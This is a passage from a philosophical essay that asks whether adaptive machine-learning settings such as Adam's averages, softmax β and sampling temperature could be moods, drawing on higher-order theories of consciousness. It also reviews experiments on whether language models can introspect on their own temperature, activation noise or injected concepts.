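That is Eldar's m, and it has a similar effect. After several good surprises, Adam's momentum keeps raising c, which raises the agent's value estimate for every situation, including those it hasn't visited lately. This doesn't hold if the agent trains on a shuffled store of old experiences, as many do, because the average then no longer tracks recent surprises. But if an agent learns from experiences as they arrive, one of Adam's many averages may meet the published definition of mood without anyone having intended it.

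Eldar and colleagues identify mood by what it tracks and how it affects learning. They leave open how the brain represents momentum, though they mention serotonin and dopamine as candidates. They therefore can't reject Adam's average for c as a mood just because it is a number in a computer's memory.

### Excluding Adam by requiring a global setting

A defender could require a mood to be global, as in Sizer's theory, meaning that one state affects the whole system. This requirement excludes Adam's step sizes, since a large gradient on one weight changes only that weight's step size.

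But an engineer could easily make Adam global by averaging the squared gradients over all the weights. In the earlier example, the two weights with gradients of 10 and 0.1 would then share a step size of about 0.00014. This version stores less information and trains the second weight much more slowly, so it would be strange if this simplification gave Adam a mood.

Engineers already use global settings that adapt. One common learning-rate schedule tracks a network's error on examples it hasn't trained on. If the error stops improving for, say, ten passes through the training data, the schedule cuts α for the whole network from 0.001 to 0.0001. This single number affects all the network's learning and responds to a lack of progress, and Carver and Scheier thought affect responds to something similar. The cut also lasts, since α usually stays low for the rest of training. Despite these similarities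 to a mood, few people would say the network had become discouraged.

Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, is a stranger example. It rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random as well as for doing the task, and a temperature sets how much weight randomness gets. In the automatic version, the designer chooses a target level of randomness, and the program raises the temperature when the agent's choices are less random than the target and lowers it when they are more random.

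Suppose an agent with two levers is set to choose the better one 80% of the time. When their estimated values differ by 0.5, it needs a temperature of about 0.36. If the agent then learns that the difference is really 2, it needs a temperature of about 1.44. The temperature has quadrupled, but the agent still chooses the better lever 80% of the time. When there are many situations, the program adjusts the average randomness across them, so choices may change in some. Still, the adjustment is meant to keep the agent's behavior steady, whereas a person's mood usually shows in how their behavior changes.

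Requiring moods to be global settings therefore admits some unlikely candidates. If we apply the requirement strictly, it may also exclude real moods, since an irritable person may be short with her family but patient with a crossword.

### Requiring the setting to respond to circumstances

A context-adapted hyperparameter, by definition, responds to circumstances. This excludes constants and settings that change on a fixed schedule, such as a β that rises over time regardless of what happens to the agent.

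The requirement excludes little else. Adam's step sizes, the plateau schedule, soft actor-critic's temperature and an autopilot's gain all meet it. A stricter version might require the setting to respond to how well things are going rather than to any circumstance. That would exclude the autopilot, which looks up its gain from the airspeed, but not the plateau schedule.

Not every episode of a mood has to respond to circumstances, either. On Eldar's account, a person with bipolar disorder may swing between good and bad moods while nothing around her changes. The mechanism behind her moods normally responds to events, even if this swing does not. The requirement to respond to circumstances therefore has to apply to the mechanism, and Adam's mechanism nearly always responds to gradients.

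### Asking whose state it is

The most natural objection to saying that Adam has moods is that its averages don't belong to anything that could have one. By the time a language model answers a customer's question, training with Adam has usually ended. Engineers keep the averages in case they want to resume training, but deleting them would not change the model's answers. Similarly, a dog breeder who has lost money may become stricter about which dogs she breeds, but her strictness is not a mood of the dogs.

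A defender could therefore require the state to belong to the agent and not to the procedure that trained it. To test this, we can imagine erasing the state while the agent is in use and ask whether the agent would then act or learn differently.

The test has to include learning as well as action. In the experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people learned faster while the odds kept changing. A higher learning rate has no effect on the choice a person is making now, but it affects later choices by changing what she learns from this one. If the test covered only immediate action, it would exclude human learning rates too, which were among the settings the theory was meant to be about.

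But once the test includes learning, it no longer always excludes Adam. A household robot could keep training throughout its life, using Adam to update its network after each task. Erasing Adam's averages would change how the robot learns from later mistakes. Adam is as much a part of this robot as the mechanisms that change the connections between neurons are a part of a person. Adam therefore passes the test in this robot, even though it fails in a language model that has finished training.

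Defenders could accept this difference, since what a part does often depends on what it is part of. They would have more trouble with a critic who denied that training and use are separate. During training, the network and Adam together form a learning system, and the critic may say that the state belongs to this larger system. This suggestion is more reasonable for a simulated robot that walks around and falls over during training than for a language model learning to predict stored text, because it is doubtful that the language model and Adam together are an agent at all.

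Meta-gradient reinforcement learning also falls between the two. It learns settings such as the discount factor γ during training. The program updates the agent using the current γ, tests the updated agent on fresh experience, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have led to a better update. It then moves γ slightly in that direction, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.952. If the program uses γ only to train the agent, γ has no further effect once training ends, so it fails the test. In some versions, however, the network also receives γ as an input, so changing γ can immediately change what the agent does.

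An agent can also adapt after its training has ended. OIST describes a network that Wang and colleagues trained on tasks in which the chances of reward varied. Afterwards, it could adapt to new chances with all its weights fixed, because its internal activity tracked them. If such a network also kept a running record of its recent surprises, that record would belong to the network. Adam might have helped to train the network, but it would play no part in the network's present state.

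The following table applies the three criteria to these cases:

| State | Responds to circumstances | Affects the whole system | Still matters when the agent is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's step sizes, in training a language model | Yes | No | No |
| Learning rate that follows a timetable | No | Yes | No |
| Learning rate that falls at a plateau | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft actor-critic's temperature | Yes | Yes | Only if learning continues |
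| Meta-gradient γ | Yes | Yes | Only if learning continues or the network receives γ |
| Adam's step sizes, in the household robot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adam's average for c, in the household robot | Yes | Yes, for values | Yes |
| Mood in Eldar's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A smart thermostat's learning rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together, the criteria exclude Adam as engineers normally use it to train language models, but the thermostat in the last row meets them all. Suppose it learns when people usually come home, and its one learning rate rises whenever its forecasts have been bad for a week. The rate adapts, governs everything the thermostat learns, and matters for as long as the device is in use. Most people would find the idea that this thermostat has moods about as absurd as the idea that Adam does, so the critic can make the same reductio with the thermostat instead of Adam.

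The defender could add valence, something at stake or coordination to the list, but ordinary machines have simple versions of these as well.

### Accepting the result

Someone might accept that Adam has moods. Science has made many surprising identifications, and this one has some support from people who study mood. In *Mood as a vehicle of reinforcement learning*, a conference talk abstract, Eldar (2025) argues that research on decision-making and research on emotions and moods investigate the same core mechanisms, the basic computations of reinforcement learning. Eldar doesn't attribute moods to optimizers, but a bolder theorist could.

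If Adam counted as having moods, the word "mood" would no longer be very informative. When a colleague is in a bad mood, we know to expect short answers and to ask for favours another day. An engineer who already had the values of a and s would learn nothing more from being told that Adam is in a bad mood. The theorist would also have to say how many moods Adam has. For a network with 7 billion weights, Adam keeps 14 billion running averages, and the theory gives no way to decide whether these are 14 billion moods, 7 billion or one.

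Saying that Adam has moods also raises an ethical problem. People care about bad moods partly because they are unpleasant, so anyone who makes this claim must either worry about Adam's bad moods or deny that a bad mood is bad for whatever has it. The second option is much easier to accept, but it removes one of the main reasons for asking whether machines have moods.

### Moods as a matter of degree

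A more moderate reply is that Adam has moods, but to a much smaller degree than people do. Several of the relevant features do come in degrees. A state can affect more or fewer of a system's operations, last for a shorter or longer time, and respond to a narrower or wider range of events. On this view, asking exactly which machines have moods is no more useful than asking exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

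It is hard to know what a scale of mood should measure. If more settings meant more mood, Adam would become moodier as engineers trained larger networks, and a network with a trillion weights would be moodier than any person. If the measure were how many different operations one state affects, a phone in low-power mode might rank above an agent with Eldar's m, which affects only learning. A scale that ranked people above Adam and the phone would have to give most weight to other features, such as feeling or the tendency to have particular emotions. Adam is not known to have either, so it may score zero rather than slightly above it.

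The view also assumes that no essential feature of a mood is all-or-nothing. If moods must be felt, and a system either has experiences or does not, then a system without experiences has no mood to any degree. A defender of the view could reply that experience itself comes in degrees, but that claim is also controversial.

### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block would probably see the Adam case as an instance of a problem he described in 1978 with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature cry out and protect the injured part. Block argued that such theories are too liberal, because they attribute minds to things that don't have them.

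Block imagined each person in China doing the work of one nerve cell. They communicate by radio and together control an artificial body, so for an hour the whole system is functionally organised like a human mind. Functionalism implies that the system has a person's mental states. Block thought there was good reason to doubt this, especially for states that feel like something.

A theory that defines mood as whatever averages recent surprises and biases learning is open to the same charge because of Adam's average for c. But functionalists can answer the charge more easily here than in Block's own example, because the people of China would copy everything a mind does, while Adam's average fits only one short description of what a mood does. A bad mood also makes someone dwell on old grievances, take a neutral remark as an insult and turn down an invitation they would normally accept. If all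 of this is part of a mood's role, Adam and the thermostat play hardly any of that role.

This reply keeps functionalism about moods but gives up the claim that the setting is sufficient for a mood. The fuller role involves grievances, insults and enjoyment, so only something that already has a fairly rich mental life could have a state that plays it. Cassaghi's account of moods as knobs has the same consequence.

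Functionalists also can't define the role too narrowly. If they required everything that a human mood does, they would exclude an octopus that became withdrawn for days after a fight, just because it couldn't turn down invitations as a withdrawn person might. Block called this opposite mistake chauvinism. Functionalists need a role broad enough to include the octopus and narrow enough to exclude the thermostat, and neither the equation for m nor the three criteria in the table provide one.

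## What would a higher-order representation of such a setting represent?

An irritable person often notices her irritability, whereas a thermostat whose learning rate rises after a week of bad forecasts is not aware of the change. Some philosophers think this kind of awareness is what makes a mental state conscious. Their theories suggest another way to distinguish people from thermostats, since a changed setting might be a felt mood only in a system that represents its own state in the right way. But that representation must be about something, and a thought about the value of β is very different from a thought about being unsettled.

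### Being aware of one's own states

The philosopher David Rosenthal has defended the best-known theory of this type since the 1980s. He starts from the fact that people have mental states they are not conscious of. A driver absorbed in conversation may remember nothing of the last few miles, although she must have seen the road. According to *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2008), such theories share the principle that a mental state is conscious when the person who has it is suitably conscious of it. In Rosenthal's own version, a driver consciously sees a red light when she also has a thought that she is seeing something red. This thought is higher-order because it is about her seeing, which is itself a mental state.

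A thought about one's own mental state makes that state conscious only if it asserts something, so wondering whether one is sad does not make sadness conscious. The thought must also seem direct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, someone who works out with a psychiatrist's help that she wants to kill her boss may know about the desire without feeling it. But Rosenthal rules out only inferences that the person is aware of making. If someone unconsciously notices the spring in her step and her smile, and unconsciously infers that she is cheerful, he accepts that her cheerfulness has become conscious.

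The higher-order thought is itself usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only when the person has a further thought about it, as when she deliberately examines her experience. This prevents an infinite regress and means someone can feel gloomy without reflecting on her gloom.

Critics of higher-order thought theories object that a person looking at a city from a tower would need a huge number of higher-order thoughts, or a few very complicated ones, to be conscious of everything she sees. Peter Carruthers avoids this by requiring only that a state be available to such thoughts. The objection hardly applies to a setting such as β, because β is a single number.

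### A version for emotion

In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown extended the approach to emotion. They define fear as the conscious feeling one has when in danger. Their main example is a person who sees a snake at her feet. Her brain unconsciously combines the sight of the snake with what she knows about snakes. A further representation of that combined state makes her aware that something dangerous is present. To feel fear, she must also represent herself as the one in danger.

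Meanwhile, circuits centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, make her freeze and make her heart race. They also activate arousal systems that release neuromodulators, which change information processing across much of the brain, including the cortical network that produces her conscious experience. She may notice that she has frozen and her heart is racing, and this can bring to mind her "fear schema", the knowledge about fear that she has built up since childhood.

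The neuromodulators here contribute to fear by affecting the network that represents her situation, but LeDoux and Brown don't claim that the network also represents the neuromodulators' levels. If noradrenaline lowered her β, the change could influence her fear without her having any thought about β, just as alcohol affects people's thoughts even when they aren't thinking about alcohol.

LeDoux and Brown conclude that emotions are never unconscious and that nobody can be mistaken about which emotion she is feeling. They point to experiments in which threatening pictures, shown too briefly for people to report seeing them, activated the amygdala and produced bodily responses without any reported fear. People with a damaged amygdala can still feel fear. These findings are good evidence that the amygdala's response is different from the feeling of fear, but they depend heavily on what people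 report, and animals can't report their feelings.

A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux and Brown go too far in requiring an abstract representation of the self. It cites decades of work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp on emotional circuits that all mammals share, and contends that these circuits give an experience its tone before human reasoning elaborates on it.

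The difference between Rosenthal's theory and LeDoux and Brown's affects what β could be. When a man is irritable all morning without noticing, Rosenthal can say that the man has an unconscious mood, which might be a setting. If we extend LeDoux and Brown's account from emotions to moods, the man has no mood until he is aware of it, and a changed setting is at most one of the mood's causes.

### Four possible contents

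Suppose the two-lever agent's β has fallen from 5 to 1 because the levers' payouts started to change, so that it picks the better lever 62% of the time instead of 92%. If it represented what had happened to it, the representation could have any of these contents:

| Content | Concepts the agent needs | When the representation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "β is 1" | A quantity that governs its own choices | β is still 5 |
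| "I am choosing erratically" | Itself, choosing, and its usual way of choosing | Its choices are as consistent as ever |
| "Things are unpredictable" | Its surroundings and what it would be to predict them | The payouts are steady |
| "I am unsettled" | Itself, and being unsettled as distinct from being tired or bored | It is calm, or merely tired |

"β is 1" is the easiest of these to build. A monitoring program could keep a copy of β and use it to forecast the agent's choices. If the copy were still 5 after β had fallen, the program would forecast that the agent would pick the better lever 92% of the time, and the forecast would soon prove wrong. Researchers have tested the language-model counterpart, a model reporting its own sampling temperature. But this content is nothing like a feeling. A patient who reads her noradrenaline level in a laboratory report learns a fact about herself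 but may feel no different.

A defender could correctly answer that people can be aware of a setting without thinking of it as a number, just as they knew about water before anyone knew it was H₂O. This matters for the other contents too, since a thought that one is unsettled might turn out to be about one's β. But the person would then be aware of β *as* being unsettled, and the resemblance to a mood lies in this way of being aware of it.

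The thought "I am choosing erratically" is closer to what people notice. Someone who has changed her order three times in a restaurant may realise that something is wrong with her. However, an agent with a β of 5 also picks the better lever only 62% of the time if the levers are worth 1.0 and 0.9. Its choices look as erratic because the levers are close in value, not because its setting has changed. A thought about behaviour is also not higher-order, because behaviour is not a mental state. In Rosenthal's example, the spring in a woman's step is her evidence that she is cheerful, but the thought that makes her cheerfulness conscious is that she is cheerful.

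"Things are unpredictable" is about the levers, not the agent's mind, so it is not higher-order either. A weather forecaster can judge that the coming week is unpredictable and feel calm. This would matter less on Fred Dretske's rival theory, which holds that a state is conscious if it makes someone aware of something, even if they aren't aware of the state itself. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that subliminal perception also makes people aware of things, yet isn't conscious.

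If β represents how changeable the payouts are, as a setting that tracks volatility might, the higher-order representation would be "I am taking things to be unpredictable". This could be false even while the payouts were changing wildly, if the agent had not registered the change. Such a representation comes closer to a mood, which Clark and colleagues think is an expectation about predictability. But it leaves out whether the unpredictability is welcome, as it might be to a gambler.

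"I am unsettled" is the only one of the four that describes the agent as being in an affective state, and it is also the most demanding. A program that printed those words whenever β fell below 2 would only be restating "β is below 2" in more human terms. To have the concept of being unsettled, the agent would need to tell that state apart from tiredness, connect it with its typical causes and effects, and probably treat it as something worth ending.

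LeDoux and Brown think people acquire such concepts gradually. A child starts with fright and later learns to distinguish it from dread, panic and anxiety. English has more than three dozen words for experiences related to fear. Rosenthal argues that new concepts can change what an experience is like. For example, someone who takes a wine-tasting course may start to notice differences between wines that had tasted the same. Critics answer that a word like "oaky" describes the wine, not the taster's experience. This objection is weaker for moods, because a word like "unsettled" describes the person.

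Requiring such concepts makes felt moods hard to attribute to animals. A dog left alone in a new house seems unsettled, but it probably doesn't have the concept. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro once suggested that animals might manage with simpler thoughts, such as "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" are experiences. The dog might then think something like "this is different from usual". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to explain why such a thought would be about the dog's experience and not about the house.

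Even a higher-order representation with the right content isn't enough to make a mood conscious. Giustina, who argues that moods direct attention inward, notes that someone can believe she is darkly empty without feeling depressed. Rosenthal could reply that her belief doesn't make a depression conscious because it comes from reasoning she is aware of. This is consistent with his theory, but it means the same thought can go with a felt mood or with none, depending on how the person came to have it.

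### What people notice when they notice a mood

An experiment by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore seems to favour "I am unsettled" over the other contents. For *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), they telephoned students in Illinois on sunny and rainy days, 14 in each of six groups, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. When the interviewer did not mention the weather, students called on sunny days gave an average of about 6.6 on a ten-point scale, and those called on rainy days about 4.9. The difference almost disappeared when the interviewer casually asked what the weather was like or said that the study was about weather and mood, because students called on rainy days then gave higher ratings.

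Schwarz and Clore concluded that people ask themselves how they feel and use the answer as evidence about their lives, unless something reminds them that the feeling may have another cause. If so, the students on rainy days noticed that they felt bad, but they did not represent what had caused their mood, let alone a parameter in their brains.

The weather result has not held up well. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction in survey answers from more than a million Americans. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden found an effect of sunshine in a large Australian survey, but it was far too small to detect with groups of 14.

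A rainy day may not lower most people's moods, so these surveys may not test what people do with a bad mood. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the influence of mood on life satisfaction more directly, in nine studies with larger samples than the original, and generally found small or no effects. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that people mistake a passing mood for a fact about their lives. It also measured life satisfaction, so the researchers had to infer from people's answers what they had noticed about their moods.

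The happiness ratings that Rutledge and colleagues collected are a more reliable guide. They followed recent reward prediction errors, although nobody had asked the participants to track them. We would expect this if people represent themselves as being in an affective state, and that state depends on how things have been going. But the experimenters supplied the word "happy", so the ratings don't establish that people think of their moods this way unprompted.

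In some cases that LeDoux and Brown discuss, people seem to notice something vaguer still. When surgeons stimulate the amygdala electrically, patients sometimes report fear or anxiety, but their reports tend to be imprecise. LeDoux and Brown suggest that the stimulation may produce a distressing arousal, which the patient then interprets as fear. If moods sometimes work like this, a person first notices that she feels bad or agitated, and her description of herself as "unsettled" is partly an interpretation.

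"I am unsettled" is therefore the best of the four descriptions of what someone represents when she feels unsettled, because the other three either aren't about a mental state or leave out everything affective. The argument for this comparison is fairly strong, but the argument that feeling a mood consists in having such a thought is much weaker, since it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

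### The problem of the rock

In 1993, Alvin Goldman raised an objection to higher-order theories that philosophers call the problem of the rock. Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about a mental state make that state conscious?

William Lycan, who long defended a higher-order theory, replied that a perception of a rock can be conscious because it is a mental state, and a rock can't be because it isn't one. Robert Van Gulick and Gennaro gave a fuller answer. They hold that a conscious state is a complex that includes both the original state and the awareness of it, and that a rock can't be part of such a complex. Gennaro, in *The HOT theory of consciousness* (2005), also considers the opposite complaint, that the theory proves too little because it does not explain why conscious states feel like anything.

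Both replies to Goldman assume that the thing represented is already a mental state. That is reasonable for a perception of a rock, but it is in dispute for β. Being inside the agent isn't enough to make β a mental state. A man's cholesterol level is inside him too, and thinking about it doesn't make it conscious. If a fall in β is an unsettled mood, the thought "I am unsettled" is true and may turn an unfelt mood into a felt one. If it is only a change in a control setting, that thought is false, and an accurate thought about β would only be knowledge of a control setting.

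So we can't use a higher-order theory to show that a setting is a mood. The theory might explain how someone comes to feel a mood she already has, but whether the agent has a mood still depends on considerations such as valence and the part the state plays in the rest of the agent's mental life.

The self-monitoring agent is more like a person than the thermostat is in one respect, since it has information about its own workings. But a review of LeDoux's later book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, raises the question of why representing one's own mental contents should be anything more than ordinary cognition. The same doubt applies to the agent and to a car that monitors its own oil pressure.

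### Feeling unsettled when β has not changed

A higher-order thought can also be wrong. The agent might represent itself as unsettled while the payouts are steady, its β is still 5 and nothing else in it has changed. Philosophers call such a thought empty, because the state it is about does not exist.

Rosenthal accepts that someone with an empty higher-order thought has the experience anyway. He cites dental patients who feel pain although the relevant nerve is dead. The noise and vibration of the drill frighten them, and they think they are in pain. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Rosenthal and Weisberg argue that consciousness is how our mental states appear to us, and that the higher-order state alone determines this appearance.

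Critics explain the dental case differently. The patients may be vividly imagining pain, or their expectation of pain may cause real pain, in which case their thought is not empty. A suggestion could similarly cause a mood, as when someone becomes tense because a friend says "You seem tense."

LeDoux and Brown rely on a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have rich visual hallucinations. They conclude that experience follows the higher-order representation, even when there is little or nothing at the lower level for it to represent. They also allow that some fear, such as dread of one's eventual death, can occur without the amygdala's contribution. They say it isn't known whether such fear feels different from fear that involves the amygdala.

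Gennaro rejects empty experiences. He holds that the theory was meant to explain what makes an existing state conscious, so if there is no such state, nothing is conscious. The following table applies the three positions to the agent, on the generous assumptions that a fall in β is an unsettled mood and that LeDoux and Brown's account covers moods:

| Theory | β falls and the agent represents itself as unsettled | β falls without such a representation | The representation occurs but β has not changed |
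|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Felt mood | Unfelt mood | Feels unsettled |
| LeDoux and Brown | Felt mood | No mood | Feels unsettled, perhaps differently |
| Gennaro | Felt mood | Unfelt mood | No felt mood |

According to Rosenthal and to LeDoux and Brown, the agent could feel unsettled with any value of β. A fall in β might still be the usual cause of feeling unsettled, just as dogs are usually part of the reason people see dogs, even though people can also hallucinate them. But causing a feeling is different from being that feeling, so these theories give little support to identifying felt moods with settings.

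Gennaro's position keeps the setting essential, and so do theories that make the awareness part of the state it is about. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, calls these theories joint-determination models and notes that they differ over how to handle misrepresentation. Vincent Picciuto's version is designed to rule out mismatches. In it, the higher-order part of a conscious state works like a pair of quotation marks around the lower-order part, and so can't misdescribe it. But the content Picciuto puts between the quotation marks is perceptual, such as green. A β of 1 would fit there only if it had a content of its own, and at most it might represent something like changeability.

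Ned Block has a different objection to empty thoughts. Pain is awful and arousing, and he sees no reason why merely thinking that one is in pain should be either. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that seeming to be in pain is enough for conscious pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this answers Block's point that we wouldn't expect merely thinking one is in pain to matter to a person in all the ways that pain does.

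If Block is right, the unpleasantness of feeling unsettled must come from the state the thought is about. A β of 1 can't supply it, because it is neither good nor bad. If an agent accurately represented its low β, neither the thought nor the setting would be unpleasant. The running record of surprises in Eldar's model, m, would be better for the agent to represent, since it is at least negative when things have been going worse than expected.

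## Can a system detect its own setting except through what it does?

An agent's setting can cause it to think "β is 1" or "I am unsettled" only if information about the setting reaches the part of the agent that does the thinking. Someone who has changed her order three times in a restaurant can get that information by observing her own behavior, and so can the waiter. It is harder to say whether she also gets it from the inside. Language models are a good test case because they have a real global setting, the sampling temperature, which researchers can change and then ask the model about.

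### Where the temperature acts

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. The network processes the text so far and scores every possible next word. After the network has finished, a separate step draws a word at random using the same softmax rule as the two-lever agent, with β equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

Suppose "water" scores 3 points more than "milk" and no other word has a real chance. The program picks "milk" about 0.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 5% at 1 and 12% at 1.5. The network computes the same scores in all three cases, so its activations contain no information about the temperature. The temperature can affect what the network computes next only by changing which word it reads.

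A more capable model would be in the same position. The arrangement can also mislead experimenters. If a model must say in one word whether its temperature is high or low, and "low" scores 1 point more than "high", it will answer "high" 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 34% of the time at 1.5. Its answers then correlate with its temperature even though it has detected nothing, because a higher temperature makes the less likely answer to any question more common.

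### Judging the temperature from a sentence

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 about its own temperature setting, using 0.5 as a low temperature and 1.5 as a high one. When they asked only for an estimate, the model usually denied having a temperature, and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. It did better when they had it write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

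Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence, which in turn shaped the answer. They do not count as introspection another Gemini model's account of how it had composed a poem. That account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done, so it was probably imitating what human writers say. Comșa and Shanahan used the elephant sentences to clarify a concept, so they did not measure how often the model was right, and they note that some of its other answers were wrong.

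In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge their own temperature. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one in no particular style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). Each model answered every request three times at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, giving 567 sentences per model, and judged its temperature after each sentence. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature was. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

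In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and showed each one, with the prompt that had produced it, to all four models. The models judged the temperature no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own than about another model's. A single sentence involves few choices, so this result may not hold for longer texts. But it is evidence against the models having inside information about their temperature, because a model with such information could have beaten chance even when the sentence didn't help.

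### What should count as introspection?

The two teams agree on how temperature reaches the model but disagree on what to call the result. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They cite philosophers who think people know their own minds much as they know other people's, by interpreting behavior.

Song and colleagues reply with a case in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature. When he wakes, she shows him the thermometer and he says, correctly, that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, so he has introspected under the lightweight definition. That conclusion seems wrong.

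Comșa and Shanahan could answer that the whole process must take place within the subject. They already have the model write its sentence and judge it in a single response, because a model could otherwise take over another model's conversation and report on it as its own. But this requirement rules out only the experimenter's involvement, so a man who took his own temperature would still count as introspecting.

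Song and colleagues propose that introspection must give a system privileged access to itself, meaning that it provides information about the system's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is practical. If a second model can learn just as much from the same sentence, there is no point in asking the first. But this definition has the drawback of making introspection depend on other people's tools. If engineers invented an equally reliable way to read some internal state from outside, using no more computation, a model that had been introspecting on that state would no longer be doing so, although nothing in the model had changed.

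The stricter idea is closer to what we need for felt moods, because a woman who works out from her muddled orders that something is wrong may know about her state without feeling it.

### Noticing one's own unlikely words

A model might still be able to estimate its temperature better than an outsider can. When the network processes "milk", it has already given "water" a higher score. If it could count how often the chosen word was one it had scored low, it could estimate the temperature. In a hundred choices like the one between water and milk, the lower-scored word should be chosen at most once or twice at a temperature of 0.5 and about twelve times at 1.5. The count would also help separate temperature from style, which the tested models failed to do, because an odd word can have a high score when someone has asked for a crazy sentence.

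It is doubtful whether models can use their own scores in this way. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences with its answers to questions about which was better English. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should have matched those probabilities better than the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no sign of a closer match.

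*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025) gives some evidence on the other side. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a response by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, as if the model had been thinking about bread, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to have compared the word with its own earlier state. A similar comparison might reveal a high temperature, but neither study tested this by varying the temperature.

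Even if it worked, Lindsey would not call it introspection, because one of his criteria is that the internal state must affect the report without going through the words the model has already produced. It could qualify as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, since an outsider without the scores would do worse.

### Settings inside the network

Most settings are less cut off from the system they govern than sampling temperature is. For example, the maze-playing agent MC-PPO takes its mood vector as a network input, so the vector affects the agent's activations before it makes a move. With suitable training, such a network could report its vector without using evidence from its own play, but it might only be repeating a number that someone had given it.

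Neuromodulators differ from both because they change how neurons respond across much of the brain, including areas a person uses to notice and report things. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, come closer to that situation. While a model processed one sentence, they either set a random share of the numbers passing through its layers to zero (dropout) or added random noise to them. The text stayed the same and the model wrote nothing before answering, so it could not judge by its own output.

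Once the researchers' disturbance was strong enough, all eight models could pick the disturbed sentence out of a pair at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, no model said yes for more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences, and most said yes more often as the disturbance grew. Three of the eight did noticeably worse than the others. The disturbances did not make the models say yes to everything. When asked, for example, whether an English sentence was in French, no model said yes more than 17.1% of the time.

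Like β, a dropout rate is about nothing in particular and can be higher or lower, so these results show that a system can detect a contentless change in how it is working without seeing what the change makes it do. But the models detected the change only vaguely. When they had to say which kind of disturbance it was, only two became more accurate as both kinds got stronger. One of these, Qwen3-32B, recognised the strongest noise 14.5% of the time when the options were "dropout" and "noise", but 86.7% of the time when they were "masking" and "jitter".

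The disturbance also affected only one sentence, and the model processed the rest of the prompt normally. But a mood can last all day, and a model whose activations were noisy from the first word might have no normal activations to compare them with.

### How well do models detect other internal changes?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have privileged access to facts about their own behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would say, such as the second letter of its reply to a prompt, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. After further training changed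 GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour (35.4%) more often than the old (21.7%), although that training included no questions about the model itself.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model silently works out its reply and then reads off the second letter. It would then know what it is going to say without detecting any setting. On questions about long replies, such as a film review, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to hints or pressure from a user, though GPT-4o did slightly better.

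Lindsey's main experiment tested detection more directly. He told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, added the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify it. Failures were more common than successes. In one failure, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

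*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could seem to detect injected thoughts just because the injection made it readier to say yes. In one condition, an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 when it was about something unrelated, such as whether people can breathe underwater. But the model could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy, and which of ten sentences had received one, with up to 88%. Readiness to say yes can't explain either result. Lindsey had checked for the same bias in Claude and found none.

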